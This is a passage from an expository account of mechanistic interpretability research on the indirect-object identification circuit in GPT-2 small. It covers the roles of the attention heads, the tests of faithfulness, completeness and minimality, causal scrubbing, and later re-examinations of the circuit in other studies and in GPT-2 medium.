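The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the next question was why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The key at "Mary" can't explain this, because the residual stream there depends only on "When Mary", before either name has been repeated. That leaves the query at the last token as the explanation.

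Wang and colleagues ran path patching again with the name movers' queries as receivers, and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched the connections from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They called the four *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject's name.

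The S-inhibition heads mostly attend from the last token to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They attend little to the first "John", so the information they use to keep the name movers from attending to it must come from the second.

### How the model detects the repeated name

A head at the last token would have trouble identifying the repeated name by itself. Attention is a weighted average, so a head that puts 0.3 of its weight on each of two copies of "John" gets much the same result as one that puts 0.6 on a single copy. According to the TransformerLens demo, the repetition is easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to look for an earlier match to the current token.

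The searches support this. Wang and colleagues patched connections from heads at the second "John" to the values of the S-inhibition heads, and found four heads whose connections had a significant effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called *duplicate-token heads*, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

Attending to "went" is normal for an *induction head*, the later head in circuits like the one that continued "Maria" with "Stone". Induction heads depend on *previous-token heads*, the earlier heads in such circuits. Wang and colleagues looked for these by searching for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at "went", and found heads 2.2 and 4.11.

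They then tested all of these heads on text with no grammar, a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once, and measured where each head attended during the second half. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy, and among the 20 heads that did most to raise the score of the correct next token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. The labels therefore apply well beyond sentences about gifts.

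Wang and colleagues classed three further heads as fuzzy versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads. These three affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues think they strengthen the signal from the others. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" but also to the words in between, and it failed the test on random tokens. On ordinary web text it usually attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to the earlier occurrence. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend weakly to "went".

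Induction heads were unexpected in this circuit because the task never requires the model to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "went" after the second "John". The TransformerLens demo calls them overkill, since the model already has simpler heads that detect repeats. It tentatively suggests that the induction heads already existed to continue sequences, and that training could reuse them to detect repeats because they respond only when a token recurs. If that is right, knowing what a head does in one task may not reveal its role in another, and larger models could contain many such cases.

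Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence is weaker for these early heads than for the name movers. They did not have time to examine whether the parameters of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens, or how the induction heads pass on a position instead of predicting a word.

### The circuit on one sentence

Wang and colleagues worked from the output back to the input, but the table lists all 26 heads in roughly the order in which they act on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Eight of them are backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found only after removing the name movers.

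| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals a repeat and where the first copy is |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals a repeat and where the first copy is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
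| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last "to" | varies | mostly takes over if the name movers fail |

At the fifth token, "went", the previous-token heads record that the token before it was "John". "John" appears again five tokens later. There, the duplicate-token heads locate the earlier "John" directly, while the induction heads locate it indirectly, by matching the current "John" to the record at "went". Both groups add information about the position of the first "John" to the stream at the second.

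The model uses that information at the last token, where the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and bring the information forward. This changes the queries of the name movers in layers 9 and 10, which then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise that name's score. The negative name movers partly lower the score, but "Mary" still scores well above "John".

The TransformerLens demo also tests this sequence. It runs the model on a sentence in which the other name is repeated, so that the model gives the opposite answer, and patches in the residual stream from the original sentence at one layer and one position. Up to about layer 7, patching at the second occurrence of the repeated name restores the original answer almost completely. After layer 8, patching works only at the last token. The information about the repeat therefore moves from the repeated name to the last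 token in the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads.

The demo also separately patched where heads attend and the values they read. Changing where they attend mattered for the early and late heads, and changing the values mattered for the middle ones. This also fits the circuit, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second name in both sentences but read different information there, while the name movers have to attend to a different name.

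The circuit uses 18% of the model's heads but 1.1% of all head-position pairs, because it includes each head only at the token position where that head performs its function. It includes no MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without them (ablating all but the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1). Wang and colleagues left these layers running normally while they searched for the circuit, so its 26 heads depend on them in ways that the circuit doesn't describe.

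### The token signal and the position signal

The signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers could carry a name, in effect "avoid John", or a location, in effect "avoid the second name in the opening clause". Both would have the same result in the original sentence.

To separate the *token signal* from the *position signal*, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences and patched the output of the four S-inhibition heads into the run on the original, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John but its first occurrence has moved, so only the position signal is inverted. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the repeated name is now Mary but its first occurrence is in the original place, so only the token signal is inverted. Unrelated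 names, such as Alice and Bob, make the token signal uninformative.

The table shows the mean logit difference after each patch. Positive numbers mean that the model still prefers the right name.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal changes the model's answer in every row. Inverting the token signal alone only weakens the preference. Wang and colleagues summed this up in a formula:

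logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. With the original position and an unrelated name, the formula gives 2.31 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 2.31, and the measured value is 2.45. With an inverted position and the original name, it gives 2.31 × (−1) + 0.99 × 1 = −1.32, and the measured value is −0.99. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

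It is surprising that a sum works at all, given the many nonlinear steps between these heads and the output. But all six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by about 0.28 on average, so a constant term would have improved the fit.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own sentences, without the unrelated names, and did include a constant:

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok

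The numbers are a little smaller, but position again counts for more than twice as much as the name. This is good evidence for the original finding, though it comes from the same model and the same four heads.

Mueller and colleagues asked whether different heads carry the two signals, which Wang and colleagues had not tested. They tried assigning each signal to every subset of the four heads, and scored each assignment by how well the formula predicted the result of patching only those heads. Their preferred split puts the position signal in 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal in 8.10, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Putting the token signal in 7.9 and the position signal in the other three does almost as well, with errors of 2.80 and 2.52. The fit improves somewhat when a training procedure can pick out directions within the heads' output, which suggests that some heads carry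 a mixture of both signals.

Those errors are also large for single sentences. A mean squared error of 2.45 means a typical miss of about 1.6, while the full logit difference the formula predicts is only 2.8. Some of this error probably comes from variation between sentences rather than from a wrong choice of heads. Either way, the formula describes the average much better than it predicts individual sentences.

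The position signal comes from the early heads. Wang and colleagues patched the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions, which reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads pass on the position of the first "John" but very little about the name itself. The S-inhibition heads may get the name from the second "John", since they attend to it.

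Wang and colleagues described this as heads communicating by pointers, which they had not expected. In programming, a pointer is a stored location that another part of a program uses to find something. The early heads mostly send forward a location, rather than a copy of the name "John" for later heads to match against. The name movers use this location to avoid that place in the text, whatever name is there.

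How the model encodes the location is still unclear. When Wang and colleagues patched in output from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences of "John" later but kept them the same distance apart, the logit difference hardly changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). This suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences rather than a position counted from the start. But this is one experiment, and Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists the encoding as an open question. Answering it would require explaining how the early heads compute a distance from the position table.

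### The backup name movers

Most functions in this circuit involve several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected given that these heads had the strongest direct effect on the right answer.

When they repeated the first search with the name movers still ablated, some heads that had previously contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 now pushed towards it.

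Path patching shows that the three name movers normally account for most of the direct effect on the model's output. Ablation alone would suggest that they hardly matter, but both measurements are correct, because removing these heads changes what the remaining heads do.

Wang and colleagues added eight of the newly active heads to the circuit as *backup name mover heads*, but not all of them work the same way. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score for "John", which makes "Mary" more likely.

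The number of backup heads, eight, is partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that weren't already in another class and whose effect was above 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. In an abstract for an earlier version of the paper, they counted 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26. According to the TransformerLens demo, they also added 9.0 to the backup heads and dropped 11.3 in a revision. The exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's performance because each backup head contributes so little, but it does mean that the circuit has no sharp boundary.

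Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it might learn substitutes for them. They had no direct evidence for this, and later studies looked for other causes. Nanda lists two other open questions: when such compensation occurs, and what the negative and backup heads do outside this task.

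Early signs also suggested that other models solve the task differently. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the two names' scores, but some of those heads attend to neither name. Nanda passed on a suggestion from Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the original study, to examine GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small but seems to do the task through a chain of MLP layers.

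## How the circuit fared in its authors' tests, and what the work cost

The backup heads suggested that a first search could miss some of the ways GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task, so Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads against three criteria. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the whole model, *complete* if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it includes nothing else.

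All three criteria use one measurement, F(C), which is the average logit difference when every attention head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated. The MLP layers and layer normalisation run as usual. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56.

### Faithfulness

The faithfulness score is the gap between the two averages:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's score and the full model's score of 3.56. The gap is 13% of the model's score, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. The circuit alone makes the right name about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model. Later researchers found that the 87% depends heavily on how one runs the test. Even in the original paper, a table in the appendix implies a score of 2.62 for the same circuit, or 74% of the model's, though the table may come from a different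 run or an earlier version of the circuit.

Because F is an average, errors on individual sentences can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 2 on one sentence and 5 on another, while a circuit gives 5 on the first and 2 on the second. Both average 3.5, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though it is off by 3 on each sentence.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model to show that measuring faithfulness can also fail to reveal missing parts of a computation. The model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side. They share no parts, and the model combines their results with an OR, so either one is enough for the right answer. A researcher who found only C₁ would measure perfect faithfulness despite missing half of the computation.

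To catch this, Wang and colleagues remove the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and check that the two still agree. If K is a set of heads in the circuit, and C \ K means the circuit without them, then

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small for every possible K. In the imaginary model, let K be the whole of C₁. The circuit now has nothing left and can't do the task, but the model still has C₂ and does it perfectly. The large gap reveals that C₁ was incomplete.

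A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K. Testing each on 200 sentences, once for the circuit and once for the model, would take about 27 billion runs. Wang and colleagues judged a full search intractable. A large computing cluster could probably complete it today, but each additional head doubles the number of sets.

They tested a sample instead, removing ten random sets of heads and also whole classes, such as all the name movers. Removing a class is a natural test because a circuit that lacked the backup heads would fail without its name movers, while the full model would still work. The gaps between the circuit and the model were small in all of these tests, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

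Their last method deliberately searched for sets of heads whose removal produced a large gap. Starting with the intact circuit, a program picked ten heads at random, removed whichever one widened the gap most, and repeated the process with the heads that remained. This greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence), which would be zero if the model had no preference between the names.

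Since the criterion covers every possible set, one gap of that size is enough for the circuit to fail. Wang and colleagues say it does not pass the most challenging tests, but they couldn't tell what was missing. The four sets they list mix heads from different classes. One consists of 10.7 (a negative name mover), 5.5 (an induction head), and 2.2 and 4.11 (both previous-token heads). All four include at least one induction head and one previous-token head, so perhaps the model has further ways to detect the repeated name. They left this question for future work.

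### Minimality

A complete circuit could still contain heads that do nothing for the task. Removing each head to see whether the circuit gets worse won't reliably identify them when heads can replace one another. In the imaginary model, the full circuit consists of C₁ and C₂ together, and removing part of C₁ makes a difference only if C₂ is also removed, because C₂ works on its own.

The minimality test therefore allows the researcher to remove some other heads first. For each head v, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

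|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large, where K ∪ {v} means K together with v. For most heads, Wang and colleagues let K be the rest of the head's class. A few needed a more careful choice. Some of the results were:

| Head tested | Heads removed first | Score before removing it | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 5.5, induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
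| 7.3, S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.0, backup name mover | other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they had not interpreted irrelevant parts. But 1% is a low threshold, and head 9.0 changed the score by only 0.04, and only after many other heads had been removed. A head also passes the test if removing it improves the circuit's score. This is expected for the negative name movers, but it also happened with 9.6, one of the three main name movers, after the other two had been removed.

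A partial search can prove minimality, since one good choice of K is enough to show that a head matters. A pass on minimality is therefore final once the researcher has accepted the threshold, but a pass on completeness can be overturned if someone later finds a worse set.

### A simpler circuit with a better score

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built what they call a naive circuit, with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It has the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the two previous-token heads, but only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It leaves out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads.

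The naive circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, which means it accounts for about 97% of the model's performance by this measure, compared with 87% for the full circuit. But it omits two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to be among the strongest direct influences on the answer.

The minimality results suggest that the naive circuit gets a near-perfect score because the effects of two omissions roughly cancel. It leaves out the two negative name movers, and removing those from the full circuit raised the score to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. It also leaves out the backup and fuzzy heads, which mostly push the score up, so omitting them brings it back down.

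The naive circuit did much worse than the model in completeness tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both. For example, removing the three name movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads dedicated to copying the right name to the output, while the model loses only 5% of its logit difference. However, the greedy search found removals that opened similarly large gaps between the model and each of the two circuits. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore helped it match the model under ordinary removals, but not under the worst ones.

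A low faithfulness score is good evidence against a circuit, since an explanation that can't reproduce the behaviour must lack something. A high score is much weaker evidence in a circuit's favour, because the higher-scoring of these two circuits leaves out more of what the model does.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. To test this, they added a short sentence to the usual templates that repeats the right name. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the opening about John and Mary going to the store and the part about John's gift. The right answer is still "Mary".

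The extra sentence might worsen the model's predictions simply by making the text longer. The control texts were the same except that the extra sentence repeated the other name, as in "John had a good day", so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

| Test sentences | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
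| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4% when the right name was repeated, and fell slightly in the control. So repeating "Mary" caused the errors, as predicted. The result also counts against the rival procedure of finding the most recent name and outputting the other one, which would give "Mary" every time.

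But the model still preferred the right name in 76.6% of these sentences, even though both names are duplicates, so discarding duplicates can't be the whole explanation either. Wang and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand this behavior. They observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which can't happen in the sentences they used to derive the circuit. Variengien includes this question in Nanda's list of open questions and marks it as hard.

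Wang and colleagues also say that, with enough effort, someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. The prediction assumes only that the model detects repeated names, and it would be the same whichever heads detected them, so it supports the general procedure more than the specific 26 heads. The circuit did make the search quick, as one member of the team found the examples after about an hour of thought.

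### A stricter test by one of the authors

Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood developed to check whether an explanation of a model accounts for its behaviour. The experimenter lists the routes through the model that matter according to the explanation. Those routes get the original sentence, and all others get a sentence from the same template with different names. If the explanation is right, the model's answer should change little.

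The circuit did much worse than in the faithfulness test. Its average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original, even though Variengien let information pass through MLP layers anywhere along the circuit's routes. A second version allowed more routes into the early heads but only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. Its average was 0.83, or 22% of the original.

Variengien gives two reasons why the figure fell from 87% to 50%. First, activations from another sentence contain specific wrong names, so they disrupt the model more than averages do. Second, the faithfulness test selects heads but not the routes between them, so a name mover could still read the output of any other head in the circuit, including heads it was not supposed to read directly. Causal scrubbing cuts those connections.

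The scrubbed model's logit difference also varied widely across 100 samples, with a standard deviation of 2.13, larger than either average. In the unaltered model, the standard deviation is only about 30% of the average. With that many samples, the averages should be accurate to within a few tenths, but the scrubbed model must have given the wrong name a higher logit on many individual sentences. Variengien suspects that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

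Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of routes for explaining the behaviour, but that many other routes also matter and nobody has a short way to describe them. After seeing the results, Variengien thought less of the explanation but did not strongly question the paper's claims. That seems fair for the claims about what individual heads do, but the claim to have found the parts that complete "the bulk of this task" looks weaker given the 50% figure.

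### What the study left unexplained

The largest gap in the explanation is the MLP layers. The task depends on them, but Wang and colleagues kept them running in every test of the circuit, so the scores do not measure any explanation of what they do. Layer normalisation is also unexplained.

Another gap is in the middle of the circuit, where the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The rest of the procedure depends on this step. Wang and colleagues searched for heads that influence the S-inhibition heads' queries, which should help determine where those heads attend, but found no significant effect. The fuzzy heads influence the keys, but Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads pick out the second "John".

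They also omitted several checks for lack of time:

- whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-token heads are built to match a token with an earlier copy of itself
- whether the OV matrices of those heads copy information from the position table
- whether the parameters of the induction heads show the same copying, and the same reliance on previous-token heads, as the experiments on repeated random tokens suggested.

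These checks examine parameters, but most of the study examines activations, which show what a head does on the sentences tested. An account of the parameters could explain why the head does this and might predict its behaviour on other text. Variengien thought that 4.11, one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, could be fairly easy to explain from its parameters because it attends almost perfectly to the preceding token.

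### The cost of one behaviour

The searches needed little computing. A search with path patching tests up to 144 heads, and each test takes two new runs per pair of sentences if the researcher saves and reuses the first two runs. With 200 pairs, one search takes about 58,000 runs. Wang and colleagues describe eight such searches: two for heads that write to the output, before and after removing the name movers, and six for heads that affect the queries, keys or values of other heads. Together they take under half a million runs. The model is so small, and the sentences so short, that a single modern graphics processor could do this in minutes.

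The study mostly required human labor. Its five authors do not report how many hours they spent, but they had to choose a task, write templates that line up token by token, and design a new experiment for each kind of head they found. Design mistakes could also mislead them. In an early version of the study, they took the averages for ablation from the task sentences themselves, which made it wrongly seem that removing the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect.

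Redwood Research described the daily work in October 2022, when it was recruiting people to explain more behaviours in the same way. One of its researchers said they would notice something odd, form a vague idea about it, design a test, think "oh cool, I was kind of right but also kind of wrong", and then start again. Hunches about parts of the model were easy to form but hard to test properly, because a careless test could rule out an idea that was partly right. Redwood planned to take on 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, with a week of training first. Most would probably work on GPT-2 small or slightly larger models.

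The process is hard to automate fully. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the steps that this and similar studies had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, and decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons. They then patch connections one at a time to remove those that seem unnecessary, and often start again with different prompts or a finer division. Conmy and colleagues call the reliance on human inspection a major obstacle to explaining larger models and more complicated behaviours. They automated the patching, but a person still had to choose the behaviour and work out what the remaining parts do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the manual approach depends on subjective choices about which parts to test.

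The researchers put this effort into a behaviour they chose partly because it looked easy. In Redwood's announcement, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the study, calls such work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Shlegeris suspects that tasks with such a simple solution are the exception. When Redwood tried to work out how a model chooses between "is" and "was", the choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guesses that this is closer to what language models do most of the time. Better tools could speed up experiments on such behaviours, but there might be no short list of heads to find.

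## What later studies of the same circuit found

Researchers have re-examined the indirect-object circuit more than any other circuit in a language model. They have used different tests, sentences and models, and have tried to automate the search for this kind of circuit.

### How the ablation changes the score

The original study reported that the circuit's 26 heads accounted for 87% of the model's performance, based on one particular ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define such a test.

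| Choice | Options | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | layers, heads, neurons, features | heads |
| What to replace | a part's whole output, single connections, or whole routes | whole outputs |
| What to replace it with | zeros, an average, noise, or activations from another input | an average |
| Where in the text | every token position, or chosen ones | chosen ones |
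| Direction | disrupt a normal run, or restore an altered one | disrupt a normal run |
| Which parts | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating individual connections, the scores rose substantially. When they also followed the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They found this concerning because that version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Variengien's stricter test, which had also ablated connections but replaced their activations with ones from other sentences,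 gave a score of 50%.

When the test ablated whole heads, replacing their activations with those from a different sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the scores. Across the methods, scores ranged from above 100% to below 0%, and a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name.

The score also depended on details that papers rarely discuss. It rose steadily with the number of reference sentences in the average, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause. It also changed with whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Both average 3, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average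 140%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure on their sentences as well.

Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of this variation arises because the score is divided by the model's logit difference, which is close to zero when the model barely prefers either name. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average, but not on many individual sentences.

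### Different ablations test different tasks

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice among these ablations until the researcher has said exactly what the circuit is supposed to do. They show this with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written instructions, so the true algorithm is known. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a string of letters, what share of the letters so far were "x". To do this, one attention head needs each letter's position, which it gets through a connection from the input.

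If a researcher replaces what that connection carries with zeros, the model fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If the researcher instead uses what it carried on another string, nothing changes, because the third position is still third in any other string, and the connection seems irrelevant. Both results are right, but working out positions is part of the task only under the first test.

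The same applies to the Mary and John example. Replacing activations with their averages over the three-name sentences preserves whatever causes the model to produce a name, while zero ablation would remove that too. Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task". They therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to those who want only the choice between names.

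One can accept these results and still defend the original circuit. The 87% measures how much of the average preference between two names survives when only these heads can respond to which name is repeated. It doesn't show that the study explained 87% of the computation, or that the circuit describes what happens on any given sentence. The evidence for what individual heads do is separate from that score. The name movers copy names, and the induction heads behave as expected on random tokens, whatever ablation one uses to test the whole circuit.

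### Why accuracy can be 99.3% or 79.7%

The difference between ranking one name above the other and producing a name at all also explains why GPT-2 small scored 99.3% in the original study but 79.7% when Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted only exact matches. A model that writes "the" fails their test even if it ranks "Mary" far above "John". They describe their result as within the range of the original study, but the original score measured how often the model ranked the correct name above the other, even if it ranked another word first.

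Their choice of objects accounts for much of the rest. Without the sentences about "the keys", accuracy was 92.5%, close to the 92% that Mueller and colleagues found when the model could choose from its whole vocabulary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also generated five batches of 300 sentences. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%.

They had hoped to explain the failures using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrote the residual stream before layer 8 in terms of 24,576 features. In the first batch, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest was the feature for cryptographic keys, but removing it did not help, and it ranked first in only one of the five batches. The features also predicted failures no better than the raw activations did. A simple classifier scored 0.927 using the 100 most relevant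 features and 0.929 using the stream's 768 raw activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The circuit probably can't explain these failures either, since it covers only the choice between the two names.

### The circuit on sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on sentences that repeat both names, and it usually still ranked "Mary" above "John". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the circuit on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the sentence about John's gift, and in a longer version they mentioned Mary a third time. The table gives the mean logit difference over 200 sentences of each type.

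| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on sentences that the circuit's supposed procedure can't solve. On sentences that mention Mary three times, the circuit's score was 259% of the model's.

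Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes its duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces those heads' outputs with averages, so later heads receive no signal that "Mary" is also repeated. This effectively marks "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

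This can't happen on the original sentences, where only one name is repeated, so no test on those sentences could have revealed it.

To see how the model handles the new sentences, Nainani and colleagues restored connections that the test had cut. Letting the early heads respond to the second "Mary" made the circuit worse at the task but much closer to the model. This added 10 connections to the original 110 when Mary was mentioned twice, and 20 when she was mentioned three times. The circuit kept all 26 of its heads. When the researchers repeated the path-patching searches, they found that the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and early heads mattered, and they found no important new ones.

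That is good evidence that the heads keep their roles on sentences other than those used to find them. But it is also evidence against the circuit as a complete description, because a list of heads and positions that fits one kind of sentence led to badly wrong predictions about a slightly longer one.

The repaired circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model picks the right name out of two repeated ones. Part of the answer may be that S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first in the opening clause, and previous-token head 2.2 responds mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues left a closer study of this to future work.

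### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path-patching searches on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 384 heads. They used 1,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in all of them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 medium separately from GPT-2 small, so the head numbers don't match, but most of the roles do. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 pass on the signal, and a larger group of name movers in later layers copies the remaining name.

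The exception is the negative head. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong answer, which helps with the task. It had the largest direct effect of any head, and the heads that influence it are mostly different from those that influence the name movers. Applying the small model's account of negative heads to the larger model would therefore give the wrong sign for this head's effect.

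Merullo and colleagues then studied a task that seems to have little to do with names. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers listed the most important 2% of heads for each task, and 25 of the 32 heads on either list were on both. The colour task used the same heads to detect the repeated word, "pencil", and to copy the answer. But in place of the inhibition heads and head 19.1, it used three heads that gather information from the question and direct the name movers towards a colour, rather than away from one.

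The three inhibition heads were active during the colour task but spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The name movers also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

This result shows that the link from inhibition heads to name movers works the same way on a very different input, although no one could use the repair in practice because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. If many tasks share parts like these, explaining a model could take much less work than finding a new circuit for each task. The amount of sharing surely varies, though. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit described earlier for comparing years in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads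 with the name circuit.

### Why some heads lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, which looks like a flaw if the name task is all one studies. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what 10.7 does on ordinary web text, and found one main function. Consider the phrase "All's fair in love and". It goes through three steps:

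1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that word.
3. It lowers the word's score, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

This behavior is called copy suppression. In the sentence about Mary and John, name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction because the word has already appeared. Repeating an earlier word is often a mistake, but here "Mary" is correct.

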